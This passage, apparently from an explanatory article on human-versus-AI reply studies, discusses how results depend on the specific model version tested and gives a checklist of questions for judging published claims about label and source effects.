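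Finally, papers often draw conclusions about "AI" from one model that is already old. The break-up advice in Festor and colleagues' 2026 paper came from a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and everyone in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' two experiments used GPT-4o. A newer model may write better replies, which would change the source effect. The label effect can also change as people use these models and update their beliefs about them. Repeating a study with a second model partly addresses this problem. The researchers who let people choose their partner did this with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, and report the same main pattern for the two combined.

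### A checklist for reading a published claim

- What did the raters believe about who was speaking, and did the researchers assign that belief at random?
- Did the question concern the words, the author or the rater's own feelings?
- Could the rater's behaviour change the replies, or did everyone see the same ones?
- Who were the humans in the comparison, how much time did they have, and would users really turn to them?
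- How many people did the researchers exclude after showing the label, and did they exclude more from one group?
- Did people compare replies directly, or rate each one by a standard that may differ for machines?
- Did anyone measure what people did, or what they would give up, as well as what they said?
- Which version of which model did people use, when, in what country and for how long?
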